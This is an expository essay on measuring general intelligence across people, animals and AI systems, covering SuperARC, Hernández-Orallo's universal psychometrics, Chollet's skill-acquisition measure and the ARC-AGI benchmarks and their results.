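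Other agents can make an environment demanding without making its rules long. The rules of chess are the same against a beginner or a grandmaster, but playing well against the grandmaster takes much more skill. A capable opponent also reacts to what the subject does, so memorising one route no longer works. Adding capable opponents would probably have separated people from Q-learning better than a world with more cells.

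Choosing the other agents is difficult. In *Turing Tests with Turing Machines*, Hernández-Orallo, Insa-Cabrera and colleagues compare the problem to sport, where judging a player requires suitable opponents and team-mates. But somebody has to judge the opponents too. In rock, paper, scissors, an agent that always plays rock gets the highest possible score against a population that always plays scissors, and the lowest possible score against one that always plays paper. The score again depends on a reference population, even if that population contains no humans. Testing each subject against many populations would help, but the tester would then have to decide how much weight to give each one.

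### One test, different interfaces

A crow, a person and a program can't take the same test through the same equipment. *The anYnt Project Intelligence Test* (Insa-Cabrera, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, 2012) therefore keeps the underlying test the same and gives each kind of subject an interface that suits it.

There is a strong case for adapting tests to the subject even within one species. *On the universality of cognitive tests* (Dowe and Hernández-Orallo, 2013) gives the example of the physicist Stephen Hawking, who could no longer speak and communicated through assistants and speech-generating equipment. A conventional intelligence test would have severely underestimated him because he answered so slowly, even though this slowness did not reflect his ability in physics.

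The 2011 experiment shows how hard it is to design a neutral interface. People saw the cells as coloured squares and the characters as abstract symbols. The team avoided images such as a skull for Evil, because symbols with a familiar meaning would give people an advantage. But having to decipher the rewards would put people at a disadvantage, so the team showed a good reward as an upward arrow in a green circle and a bad one as a downward arrow in a red circle. These are easy to understand because they have a familiar meaning, so making the rewards clear conflicts with avoiding familiar symbols.

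Q-learning received a description of the cells and a number for the reward, so it didn't have to interpret a screen, and its table kept track of past results. But it couldn't detect that a symbol had moved one cell to the left, which a person can see at a glance. Each interface made some parts of the task easier and others harder, and nobody knows whether the two effects balanced.

A tester could try several interfaces and report each subject's best score, just as one might test a rat by smell as well as by sight. But the choice of interfaces needs a limit, because some would do part of the subject's work. A screen that highlighted the cell Good was about to enter would raise people's scores without making them better at finding patterns. A description that included how far Good had got through its list would do the same for Q-learning. Reporting the range of scores across several interfaces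 would at least show how much a result depends on the interface. The claim that Insa-Cabrera and colleagues gave people and Q-learning exactly the same test is therefore true of the worlds but not of the tasks the subjects faced.

### SuperARC

*SuperARC* (Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature Communications* in June, presents a test for language models that also uses Kolmogorov complexity, and describes the test as "human-agnostic". The group, led by Hector Zenil of King's College London, treats intelligence as the ability to compress data into a short program and use that program to predict what comes next.

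The case for this view comes partly from the history of science. In an interview for Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026), Zenil gives the example of astronomers, who collected long lists of planetary positions and then found models that describe them far more briefly. Someone with such a model can also calculate where the planets will be next year.

In the main test, the group gave each model 100 short sequences of zeros and ones and asked for a formula that would reproduce each of them. It sorted the correct answers by kind. For 0101010101, a model could copy the sequence, list the positions of the ones (2, 4, 6, 8, 10), or give a rule such as "repeat 01 five times". The score is

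φ = δ₁ρ₁ + δ₂ρ₂/10 + δ₃ρ₃/100

where ρ₁ is the share of sequences for which the model gives a correct rule, ρ₂ the share for which it correctly lists positions and ρ₃ the share it correctly copies. Each δ is a number from 0 to 1 that is higher when the answers are simpler relative to the sequences.

To estimate complexity, the group ran a very large number of small programs and counted how often each short string came out. A string that many programs produce counts as simple. For a longer string, the group cuts it into pieces and calculates

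BDM(x) = Σ (CTM(xᵢ) + log₂ mᵢ)

where CTM(xᵢ) is the estimate for each different piece and mᵢ is the number of times it occurs. If a string consists of one 10-bit piece repeated eight times, its complexity is 10 + 3 = 13 bits instead of 80. The group acknowledges that cutting the string into pieces of a different size can change which sequences count as more complex.

| System | Correct rule | Correct positions | Correct copy | Wrong | Score |
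|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The group's own method | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1.000 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.042 |
| Claude 3.5 | 6% | 14% | 0% | 80% | 0.033 |
| ChatGPT-4o-Mini | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0.008 |
| ChatGPT-5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.000 |

ChatGPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro also got every sequence wrong. The group infers that newer models have become worse at abstract reasoning while improving on tests based on human abilities. *New study introduces a test for artificial superintelligence*, from King's College London, presents the results as evidence that leading models are still far from general intelligence.

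The scores are weak evidence for either conclusion. ChatGPT-5 could very probably repeat a short string that ChatGPT-4o-Mini could copy. It may have tried to find a real rule and failed, or given its answer in a form that the checking procedure couldn't use. The formula doesn't distinguish these cases from a lack of ability. A model that copied everything would score about 0.008, and so would one with the same δ that found a genuine rule for one sequence in a hundred and got the rest wrong. A simple control would be to ask the newer models just to repeat each sequence.

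Copying may also be the best possible answer, because under the theory behind the test, when a sequence is random, a program that simply prints it is usually close to optimal. But the scoring gives such a program at most a hundredth of the credit. This probably affects some of the items, since the group classes its binary sequences as either random or structured.

The method with the perfect score in the first row also supplies the estimates of complexity, so its score is not an independent result. The group says that its method excels by design. For short strings, the method relies on a precomputed table of small programs, which makes it an odd standard for a test meant to penalise systems that look up answers they have already seen.

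The group found that models scored much higher on sequences of whole numbers than on binary ones. It attributed this to memory of familiar sequences and left the whole-number items out of the main score. Memory is a reasonable explanation for a well-known sequence such as the prime numbers. But language models may also be better at finding rules in whole numbers, as most people are, and leaving the items out hides that possibility. New number sequences with unfamiliar rules would help separate the two explanations.

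A separate experiment avoids most of these problems because it measures prediction directly and a model gains nothing by copying. The group asked three forecasting models to predict the last digit of binary sequences. On structured sequences, one of them, Lag-Llama, was right 70 per cent of the time, while the other two barely reached the 50 per cent expected from guessing. All three had little success on random sequences, because random digits cannot be reliably predicted.

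Even a better version of the test would leave open whether compression is the same thing as intelligence. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe present the argument that it is, because finding a pattern also requires memory, to store and compare observations, and deduction, to check that the pattern is consistent. But some people whom others regard as intelligent excel only at particular abilities. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues themselves accept that a system could do extremely well on SuperARC without social intelligence, common sense or the pursuit of goals. They claim only that compression is necessary for the kind of understanding that science requires.

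That narrower claim is more plausible, but the scores don't seem to predict success in science either. Nautilus reports that in 2026 an amateur, Liam Price, used ChatGPT to solve a 60-year-old problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and that the model supplied the main logical breakthrough. Zenil responds to recent results of this kind by saying that such systems are no longer pure language models, because developers have connected them to tools that use explicit rules. If so, it would be worth giving SuperARC to the complete systems.

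The test also requires the subject to write down the pattern it finds as a formula or program. A crow that had learned the order in which an experimenter fills two food trays would score zero, and so would a child who could clap the next beat of a rhythm but not describe the rule. The group doesn't necessarily expect people to do well, though it considers them capable of solving the problems in principle. Many adults given a hundred strings of zeros and ones would probably copy them out or give up, and would then score the same as ChatGPT-4o-Mini or ChatGPT-5.

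## Universal psychometrics: grouping tasks by the effort needed to solve them

A crow scores zero on SuperARC because it can't write down a formula. A tester could instead accept any method that gets the right results, and rate each task by the least computation that a successful method needs. This idea is central to universal psychometrics, a programme for measuring cognitive abilities across the machine kingdom. *Universal psychometrics* (Hernández-Orallo, Dowe and Hernández-Lloreda, 2014) proposed the programme, and Hernández-Orallo developed it in the 2017 book *The Measure of All Minds*. The machine kingdom includes groups as well as individuals, so a robot swarm or a crowd of online workers could count as a single subject, as could a person with an electronic implant.

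### Tasks, pass marks and effort

In *Universal Psychometrics Tasks*, Hernández-Orallo (2018) defines a task as an interactive process that sends the agent observations, accepts actions whenever the agent produces them, and ends after a fixed time with a result between 0 and 1. The task may also give rewards along the way, but these are only hints and needn't count towards the result. For example, an animal may reach the exit of a maze without getting any rewards, or collect several and never get out. Most tasks involve chance, so each attempt is a new instance and the agent can't just repeat its last answer.

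Nobody can say how difficult Pac-Man is without deciding how many points are enough. Each task therefore has a tolerance for error, ε, and a policy π is acceptable for the task μ if

E[R(π, μ)] ≥ 1 − ε

where E[R(π, μ)] is the result to expect from the policy. With a tolerance of 0.2, a policy passes if it averages at least 0.8, even if it does terribly on a few instances.

The effort of a policy combines its length with its running time:

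effort(π, μ) = (length of π in bits) + log₂(steps π takes per attempt)

The difficulty of a task is the lowest effort of any acceptable policy. Suppose a task has only two acceptable policies. One is 20 bits long and takes 2^10 steps, so its effort is 20 + 10 = 30. The other is 12 bits long but takes 2^25 steps, so its effort is 12 + 25 = 37. The difficulty of the task is therefore 30, the effort of the 20-bit policy, even though the other policy is shorter.

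Adding these two numbers makes sense because their sum is roughly the base-2 logarithm of the number of steps a blind search takes. Someone who tries programs in order of length must try about 2^20 of them to reach the 20-bit policy. Running each for 2^10 steps takes 2^30 steps, or about a billion. Reaching the 12-bit policy takes 2^37 steps, 128 times as many. *Cognitive Tasks and Difficulty* (Hernández-Orallo, 2017) accordingly describes difficulty as the logarithm of the number of steps needed to find the simplest acceptable policy.

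This is the formula that the C-test used for letter sequences, applied to policies instead of strings. Legg and Hutter measure the complexity of the environment, but two environments with similar descriptions may need very different policies.

The time a program spends waiting does not add to the effort. In a reaction-time task, one program could check for the signal a million times a second, while another could check ten times a second and sleep in between. The program that sleeps reacts slightly later but takes far fewer steps, so it is the better policy unless the tolerance is very small.

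### Which board has fewer dots?

Talon, a dolphin in Florida, saw pairs of boards with different quantities on them and got a reward for choosing the one with less. Ana, a sea lion in Valencia, took a similar test, as have bears, pigeons, salamanders, elephants and people of various ages. In the computer version that Hernández-Orallo describes, each board has between 1 and 16 dots. The dots vary randomly in size, so the board with more dots isn't always the darker one.

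A program that counts the dots gets every instance right and is fairly easy to write. Hernández-Orallo also tried a program that, instead of counting, picks random points on each board, checks what share land on a dot, and chooses the lighter board.

| Policy | Average result | Smallest tolerance at which it passes |
|---|---|---|
| Always choose the left board | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Compare darkness using 1 point per board | 0.575 | 0.425 |
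| Compare darkness using 10 points | 0.746 | 0.254 |
| Compare darkness using 50 points | 0.8495 | 0.1505 |
| Compare darkness using 100 points | 0.8675 | 0.1325 |
| Count the dots | 1 | 0 |

Many animal studies treat 80 per cent correct as success. The program passes that mark using 50 points, without representing number, so an animal that passed this version might also be comparing darkness. Doubling the points to 100 raises accuracy by less than two percentage points, presumably because the dots vary in size, which limits how much darkness can reveal about number. If the pass mark were 95 per cent, the acceptable policy requiring the least effort would probably involve counting. The tolerance therefore affects which ability the task measures as well as how difficult it is.

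Because the instances vary at random, an agent looking for a policy also has to try each candidate several times to find out whether it is good enough. Hernández-Orallo estimates the number of attempts as

B = z² · (variance of the results) / (average result − pass mark)²

where z is 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence, and adds log₂ B to the effort. With a pass mark of 0.8, this formula gives about 97 attempts for the 100-point policy and about 200 for the 50-point policy, whose average is closer to the mark. The 50-point policy does half as much sampling per attempt but needs twice as many attempts, so the two cost almost the same to find and confirm.

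The scale does not always match what an animal finds hard. Many animals choose the larger of two amounts of food without any training, because their ancestors faced that choice often. A dolphin rewarded for choosing the smaller amount has to learn at least part of the policy. The two tasks are almost equally difficult for a computer program, since one policy is the other with the answer reversed.

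### Difficult instances and characteristic curves

Rating the difficulty of a single instance is harder than rating the difficulty of a task. The answer to both 6 ÷ 3 and 1252 ÷ 626 is 2, and if either were the only instance in its task, the best policy would be to say "2" every time. The longer division is more difficult only because it belongs to a task with many other divisions.

Hernández-Orallo's solution is to list the lowest-effort policy for the whole task at every tolerance, from most lenient to strictest. The difficulty of an instance is the effort of the lowest-effort policy on the list that solves it. In the dots task, one dot against sixteen is fairly easy, because a policy that samples a few points will usually get it right. Two large dots against three tiny ones is hard, because a policy that compares darkness chooses the wrong board, so the agent has to count.

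A tester who knows the difficulties of many tasks or instances can draw an agent's characteristic curve. Hernández-Orallo (2017) notes in *From Tasks to Tests* that looking at individual instances also helps testers choose better items, such as harder ones for an agent that has solved all the easy ones.

If difficulty is measured only by program length, every agent's curve over tasks must eventually fall to zero. A 500-bit program can't solve a task whose shortest acceptable policy is 600 bits long, because the program would itself be a shorter acceptable policy. This fall to zero isn't guaranteed when difficulty includes running time. It isn't guaranteed for single instances either, since even a very simple agent may happen to answer a hard question correctly.

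### From single tasks to abilities

Hernández-Orallo (2017) argues in *The Arrangement of Abilities* that there are infinitely many tasks, and that a separate result for each would do little to predict how an agent will behave in a new situation. Testing a specialised system on its own task may be enough, but *Just aware enough* (2026), which examines how to evaluate awareness in artificial systems, follows Hernández-Orallo in recommending tests of abilities for more general systems. An ability covers more than one task but not all of them, so someone has to decide which tasks belong together.

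Factor analysis groups tasks when the same people tend to do well on them. Universal psychometrics instead compares the policies that solve them. Regardless of who takes the test, multiplication and division belong together if one program can do both with little more effort than it takes to do one.

To make the comparison, Hernández-Orallo combines two tasks into a mixture, in which a coin toss before each attempt decides which task the agent gets. The distance between the tasks is

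d(μ₁, μ₂) = 2 · difficulty(half-and-half mixture) − difficulty(μ₁) − difficulty(μ₂)

Suppose two tasks each have a difficulty of 30. If one policy solves both, their mixture also has a difficulty of 30 and the distance between them is 0. If the mixture has a difficulty of 42, the distance is 84 − 60 = 24.

One task covers another if the best policy for the first also solves the second. For example, addition covers sums of the form 0 + x. Those sums are trivial on their own, because the agent only has to repeat x, and removing them from addition leaves the remaining sums just as difficult.

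A large distance between two tasks can mean that they need different methods or just that one is much harder. If addition has a difficulty of 30 and adding zero has a difficulty of 6, their mixture has a difficulty of 30, and the distance is 60 − 36 = 24. This is the same distance as between the two tasks that needed different methods, although anyone who can add can also add zero. Hernández-Orallo (2017) avoids much of this problem in *General Intelligence* by grouping tasks within one level of difficulty at a time.

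The tolerance also affects the distance. A policy that scores 0.8 on an easy task and 0.4 on a hard one averages 0.6 on the mixture, which may be enough to pass despite the low score on the hard task. A very small tolerance prevents this, but then some tasks have no acceptable policy. Nobody can guess the result of two coin tosses correctly every time, so with zero tolerance that task has infinite difficulty, and its distance from any other task is undefined. If testers knew the best achievable result, they could measure the tolerance from that instead of from a perfect score.

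Reliable distances between tasks would have uses beyond testing. *A starting point for making sense of task structure*, a post on the forum LessWrong, considers training an AI model that can advance vaccine design but can't design a bioweapon. If the two tasks are similar enough, removing one capability will damage the other, so developers would benefit from knowing how similar they are.

The breadth of a task might be the range of other tasks it covers. A task that covered every purely inductive task would be an excellent test of induction, and one that helped with all other tasks would measure a universal version of the general factor. Hernández-Orallo doesn't show that either task exists, and acknowledges that task breadth may not be a meaningful notion.

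### Four hundred random programs

In *AI Generality and Spearman's Law of Diminishing Returns*, Hernández-Orallo (2019) looked for a general factor in a world simple enough to test every task. The world is a ring of 21 cells, each holding a 0 or a 1. At each step, a rule updates every cell based on its own value and those of its two neighbours. Each of the 256 possible rules counts as a task. The agent can see the cells on either side of it, move, and change the cell it occupies. It gets more reward when more 1s are nearby.

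Hernández-Orallo generated 400 agents, each a random sequence of 1 to 20 simple instructions, and ran each agent under all 256 rules. About 91 per cent of the correlations between tasks were positive, but the average was 0.125. The psychologist Charles Spearman, who introduced the idea of a general factor, found higher average correlations between tests in two groups of people, 0.47 and 0.78.

A weak general factor therefore appeared even though no humans took the tests and no programmer designed the agents to be general. But the reward was the same in every task, so a program that tended to write 1s would do well under most of the rules. Hernández-Orallo accepts that this alone could explain the correlation, so the result is poor evidence for a universal general factor.

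The same paper describes a way to avoid the no-free-lunch problem, which arises when all possible outcomes count equally. The method gives equal weight to all solutions of the same difficulty, then combines the results over a range of difficulties. Some agents can then be better than others in general, though the tester still has to choose the range.

### Separating generality from capability

Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021), in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, separate how much an agent can do from how consistently it solves everything below a given difficulty. If ψ(h) is the share of problems of difficulty h that the agent solves, then

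capability = ∫ ψ(h) dh

M = ∫ h · ψ(h) dh

spread = √(2M − capability²)

generality = 1 / spread

Capability is the area under the characteristic curve. M is larger when the agent's successes are on harder problems, so for a given capability, the spread is smallest when the agent solves all the easiest problems. The group also rescales generality to run from −1 to 1. The formulas give these results for three imaginary agents on problems with difficulties from 0 to 8:

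| Agent | Capability | Spread | Generality | Rescaled generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solves everything up to 4 and nothing harder | 4 | 0 | Infinite | 1 |
| Solves half the problems at every difficulty | 4 | 4 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Solves nothing up to 4 and everything harder | 4 | 5.66 | 0.18 | −1 |

An agent that fails every hard problem can still count as general, because it has no weak subject within its range of difficulty. An agent that solves half the problems at every difficulty, by contrast, may be solving none in half the subjects. The metric can reveal this kind of specialisation without a list of subjects, which other measures of generality usually need. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* uses human ability domains, while *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a five-level scale based on the breadth of tasks an agent has mastered.

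But an agent that knows every subject and makes careless mistakes half the time would get the same curve as one that ignores half the subjects. Repeating the same items would help distinguish the two agents. The metric also applies only to the items in the test, so a pocket calculator could have infinite generality on a test made entirely of sums.

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues applied the metric to existing data on people, animals and machines. On letter series from the C-test, two programs that looked for arithmetic progressions were highly capable but less general than most of the 48 people. The programs solved some difficult series of the kind they were designed for and failed simple ones of other kinds. In data from the 2011 experiment with Good and Evil, however, Q-learning was more general than people and about equally capable.

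A separate study tested how many smells ten rats could remember, using up to 72. The rats' success declined gradually as the number of smells grew, so their average rescaled generality was only 0.28. This casts doubt on the common assumption among researchers that a rat remembers smells reliably up to a fixed limit and fails beyond it. A single figure for each rat's memory span would have hidden the gradual decline.

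The choice of difficulty measure can change the results a great deal. The group analysed 419 programs for identifying three species of iris from the dimensions of their petals and sepals. One measure of a flower's difficulty was how many of the ten most similar flowers belonged to another species. Another was how many questions it took to identify the flower with a decision tree. Switching from the first measure to the second changed which program was most capable and which was most general, and the correlation between capability and generality went from −0.32 to 0.11.

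Seven of the group's thirteen analyses measured difficulty by how other agents performed rather than by the properties of the problem. Average rescaled generality was above 0.7 in six of those seven, but in only two of the other six. Part of this difference may be circular, because if a problem counts as hard when the agents in the study do badly on it, their results will naturally get worse as difficulty rises. These seven analyses also rely on a reference population, which the metric was supposed to avoid.

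### What a system could come to do

Parents and dog trainers often care more about what a child or a puppy could become than about what it can do now. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2013) extend this idea to machines in *On potential cognitive abilities in the machine kingdom*. Potential ability usually means how likely a subject is to attain an ability, and how quickly.

*Cognitive Development and Potential* (2017), a chapter of *The Measure of All Minds*, discusses whether a universal computer could acquire any ability if someone educated it properly and speed didn't matter. In a sense it could, because someone can install any program on it. But then a new laptop with enough memory has the potential to do everything any program can do, and potential in this sense is useless for comparing laptops with crows. The question is informative only if we limit the time and how much the teacher can help.

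Hernández-Orallo and Dowe point out that potential also depends on the environments in which the subject develops. A crow that grows up with puzzle boxes may learn things it would never learn in a bare cage. A tester can't raise the same crow twice, but could make a hundred copies of a learning program, train each for an hour in a different set of environments, and report how many passed a test afterward.

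It is unclear how to assign a difficulty to learning. Finding food requires recognising it, so an animal that can already recognise food has less to learn. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues expect that difficulty would become a network of dependencies between skills rather than a single number, and leave the details to future research.

### Choices that remain

Any program that solves a task gives an upper limit on the task's difficulty, but it is much harder to show that no other program requires less effort. If difficulty depends only on the length of the shortest program, it can't be computed. If it also includes running time, it can be found by a search, though the search may still take far too long. For a task with a difficulty of 30, the search takes about a billion (2^30) steps, which a computer can manage. If the best program for translating English into Spanish were a million bits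 long, a blind search would take at least 2^1,000,000 steps. For most tasks that people care about, testers would have to estimate difficulty from something easier to measure, such as the size of a maze, and the estimate might not closely match the difficulty defined by the theory.

The tester must also decide how many attempts the agent gets. Reciting a long text that the agent has never seen requires a program that contains the text, but if the agent sees the text after each attempt, a short program can copy it next time. With unlimited attempts, a program that tries every possible policy and keeps the best one can eventually solve any solvable task, so no solvable task would need a policy longer than this program. Adding running time to the measure of effort doesn't fully solve the problem, because the search time becomes negligible when averaged over endless attempts. Hernández-Orallo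 therefore limits the number of attempts, or lets it depend on how long the agent needs to confirm that a policy works.

The reference machine matters too, though less than in universal intelligence. If the 20-bit policy took 28 bits on another machine, its effort would rise from 30 to 38, and the policy with an effort of 37 would then need less effort. An 8-bit change moves a task's difficulty by at most 8 points, whereas Legg and Hutter's weights change exponentially with extra bits. A task with a difficulty of 5,000 will stay harder than one with a difficulty of 30 on almost any ordinary machine, but the order of two tasks at 30 and 37 means little.

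Even perfect measurements wouldn't determine which groups of tasks should count as abilities. Grouping only very similar tasks might produce hundreds of abilities, while allowing larger distances might produce five. Hernández-Orallo concedes that any classification needs further criteria and is therefore partly arbitrary. In a later chapter for the OECD, *Identifying artificial intelligence capabilities*, he proposes 14 abilities after reviewing existing lists from human testing and AI. The *ADELE technical blog* describes a newer system that also fixes its abilities in advance. Neither list comes from measured distances between policies, so the choice of abilities still relies partly on categories that psychologists developed for people.

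## Chollet's measure: how efficiently a system learns new skills

Universal psychometrics tries to avoid human categories but still uses some. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, the computer scientist François Chollet (2019) argues that testers should stop trying to avoid them. He thinks people can measure general intelligence only over a stated range of tasks, and that the range of human tasks is the only one they currently know how to use. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills, and he published a set of puzzles, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), to test for it.

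### Skill that developers can buy

If someone plays chess well, we can infer that they are good at learning, because nobody is born knowing chess. This inference doesn't work for Deep Blue because, in Chollet's view, the intelligence behind its victories belongs to the engineers who built it, not the program. The same applies to the student project that averaged 96 on IQ tests.

Developers can "buy" skill, as Chollet puts it, by building knowledge of a task into a system or by giving it training data. For example, a program could store every situation it has seen in a video game along with the right move, and handle a new situation by copying the move from the most similar stored one. With enough examples it would play superbly, but it would not get better at any other game. OpenAI's program Five beat top players at the video game Dota 2 after 45,000 years' worth of play. It could handle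 only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and within days of its public release, players who weren't champions had found ways to beat it reliably.

We can therefore learn little from a high score unless we know what the system and its developers started with. Chollet wants tests of "developer-aware generalization", meaning success in situations new to both the system and its developers.

### Difficulty divided by priors and experience

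Chollet's formula starts from the shortest program that performs a task well enough. It uses three quantities, each measured relative to the length of that program:

- Priors (P) are the share of the program that the system's starting state already supplies.
- Experience (E) is the relevant new information that the system receives during training.
- Generalisation difficulty (G) is the share of the program that is still missing for someone who has the system's starting state and the shortest program that gets every training example right.

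In simplified form,

intelligence = average over the tasks in the scope of [v · G / (P + E)]

where v combines the level of skill the system reaches with the value the tester places on the task. The system gets credit for the difficulty it overcomes, divided by everything it was given. The full version also weights each possible course of training by its probability, so a system that learns a task only some of the time scores lower.

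A small example illustrates generalisation difficulty. A system has to label numbers, and its two training examples are −0.75, labelled "false", and 0.15, labelled "true". One of the shortest rules that fit is "true if above zero". The system is then tested on −0.1, for which the right answer is "true". The short rule gets this wrong, but a longer program that kept both examples and copied the label of the nearer one would have got it right. Chollet concludes that a program needs extra length to prepare for surprises, so the simplest program that fits the past may not be the best one for the future. Legg and Hutter's weights, by contrast, favour agents that prefer simple explanations.

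Now suppose the shortest good program for a new card game is 1,000 bits long. Two learning systems each start with 200 bits of it, and a course of lessons supplies another 200. System A learns the game in one pass through the lessons. System B absorbs nothing until the third pass, then reaches the same skill. Chollet counts information as new if the system hasn't yet absorbed it, so B's experience comes to 600 bits. For both systems, 600 bits of the program remain unexplained by the starting state and the lessons. A third system, C, has the whole program built in. With v set to 1, the scores are:

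| System | Priors | Experience | Generalisation difficulty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.75 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All three play cards equally well. A scores twice as high as B because it needed half as much information in total, and C scores zero because it never had to adapt.

Nobody can calculate these numbers exactly for a real task, because they depend on Kolmogorov complexity. Chollet offers the formula mainly as a guide to designing tests and accepts that other definitions may be valid. One speaker in the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to efficient learning, but agrees that efficient learning is a sign of it. The doubt seems reasonable, because an elderly mathematician who learns new subjects slowly but still proves deep theorems might score badly on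 Chollet's formula, and few people would call that mathematician unintelligent.

### The argument for a human scope

Somebody has to choose the scope that the formula averages over. By the no-free-lunch theorem, no learner beats any other over all possible problems, and Chollet thinks human intelligence is far more specialised than people assume. He compares intelligence to physical fitness. People who run well probably tend to swim and throw well too, so a factor analysis of their results should find a general factor of fitness. But that fitness is limited to a narrow range of environments, and even a very fit person could not survive on the surface of Venus.

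Human thinking has similar limits. People asked to find the shortest route through a few dots on a page come close to the best answer, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than the very simple rule of always going to the farthest remaining dot. People are good at fitting shapes together in two dimensions, much worse in three, and effectively unable to do it in four. Intelligence tests don't reveal such limits, because their designers leave out tasks that no human can do.

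Chollet concludes that a human frame of reference "is not only legitimate, it is necessary". His argument shows that a tester has to choose some scope, but not that it has to be the human one. The formula would work just as well with tasks that matter to crows. He chooses human tasks because he thinks they are the only ones people can currently assess in a meaningful way. That is a good reason if the goal is to build AI that is useful to people, but a weaker one if the goal is to compare arbitrary minds.

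A fair comparison also requires all the systems to reach the same level of skill, and to start with similar priors. In theory the priors could differ, since the formula divides by them. In practice nobody can put a figure on them, so Chollet recommends comparing only systems that start with roughly the same knowledge. For humans he takes the list from Core Knowledge, a theory in developmental psychology about the assumptions people are born with:

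- Objects hold together, don't suddenly appear or vanish, and affect one another only by contact.
- Some objects are agents, which have goals and pursue them efficiently.
- Small numbers of things can be compared, added and subtracted.
- Space has distances, directions, insides and outsides.

The tests should not rely on anything people have to learn, such as language or the concept of a cat. Chollet even rules out arrows, which the 2011 experiment with Good and Evil used to mark rewards.

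### Coloured grids

An ARC puzzle shows about three pairs of coloured grids, in which the same rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver then sees a new first grid and has to construct the second, including choosing its size. In the original version, the solver had three attempts to get every cell right. The set contained 1,000 puzzles, and Chollet kept 200 private so that developers couldn't prepare for them.

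In one puzzle, a red object moves towards a blue one until they touch. Here is a version cut down to a single row and two examples, with R for red and B for blue:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | R · · · B | · · · R B |
| Example 2 | · R · · B | · · · R B |
| Test | B · · · R | ? |

Most people would probably answer B R · · ·. But both examples also fit the rule "slide red to the right until something stops it", which would leave red where it is in the test. People prefer the first answer because they expect moving things to head towards a goal, and this expectation is one of the priors on Chollet's list.

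People wrote most of the puzzles by hand. A program generates the C-test's letter sequences, which Chollet considers a weakness because a developer who worked out how the program works could solve every item.

He also listed ARC's weaknesses. It didn't measure the generalisation difficulty of each puzzle, nobody had shown that success on it predicted success at anything else, and it scored each puzzle only as a pass or a fail. He suggested a better test would let solvers ask for more examples and score them by how much feedback they needed.

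### Results on the first two versions

People could solve most of the puzzles, but not all. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* cites a study in which 1,729 online workers averaged 64 per cent on the public evaluation puzzles. Two other testers scored 97 and 98 per cent on the private ones. Machines did worse for years. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) reports that a competition that year raised the best score on the private puzzles from 33 to 55.5 per cent.

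A second version, ARC-AGI-2, came out in March 2025. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) notes that this followed a breakthrough on the first version by OpenAI's o3 model. The new puzzles kept the format and the priors, but *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) explains that the designers tried to exclude any that a program could solve by trying huge numbers of possible rules. They also required that at least two of the people who tried each puzzle, typically nine or ten, had solved it within two attempts. So the common statement that humans can solve all of ARC-AGI-2 describes people as a group, and a typical person would score lower.

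The best competition entry of 2025 scored 24 per cent at a cost of 20 cents per puzzle, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). IntuitionLabs reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro had reached 83.3 per cent by March 2026. The competition results of December 2026 show that cheaper systems have also improved. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that four teams passed 85 per cent on the private puzzles with systems that can run offline, led by Yi-Chia Chen at 91.25 per cent. Frieder (2026) describes in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* an entry that scored 87.22 per cent on the public leaderboard using four graphics processors for twelve hours. Frieder attributes the result to many complementary choices rather than a single new idea.

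### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaces the pairs of grids with small turn-based games. The player gets no instructions and has to discover by experiment what each action does and what counts as winning. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that fixed sets of puzzles become vulnerable to overfitting as developers train models on more data aimed at the test. Some models had used the correct colours for ARC's number codes without being told which colour each number stood for, which suggests that they had seen ARC data in training.

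A tester can also measure how much experience a player needs in a game by counting the player's actions. This makes the third version closer to Chollet's formula than the first two, which gave every solver the same few examples. Counting actions matters because a player can also win by trying things systematically. In *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks*, Rudakov, Shock and Cowley (2025) tested a program on six preview games. The program had learned nothing in advance and kept a map of the states it had visited and the actions it had tried. It solved a median of 30 of the 52 levels, well ahead of the language models of the time.

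ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how the foundation, which runs the tests, set a human baseline. About 500 members of the public played the games, and the baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by those who completed it. Excluding people who gave up probably makes the baseline harder to beat.

Leading models scored below 1 per cent at the launch. Nine months later, the best had solved nearly everything under one of the two test setups:

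| Model | Standard setup | Provider's setup |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (December 2026) | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (December 2026) | 81.2% | Not reported |
| Gemini 4 Argon (December 2026) | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The setups differ mainly in what the model can remember. In the standard one, it keeps only the notes it chooses to write. In the provider's setup, the software also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. OpenAI (2026) had found the same effect with GPT-5.6 Sol in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*. NVIDIA (2026) raised Claude Opus 5's score from about 30 to 100 per cent by running it inside a more elaborate agent system. The standard setup is better for comparing companies' models on equal terms, but the provider's setup seems fairer for comparisons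 with people, because people don't lose their train of thought after every move.

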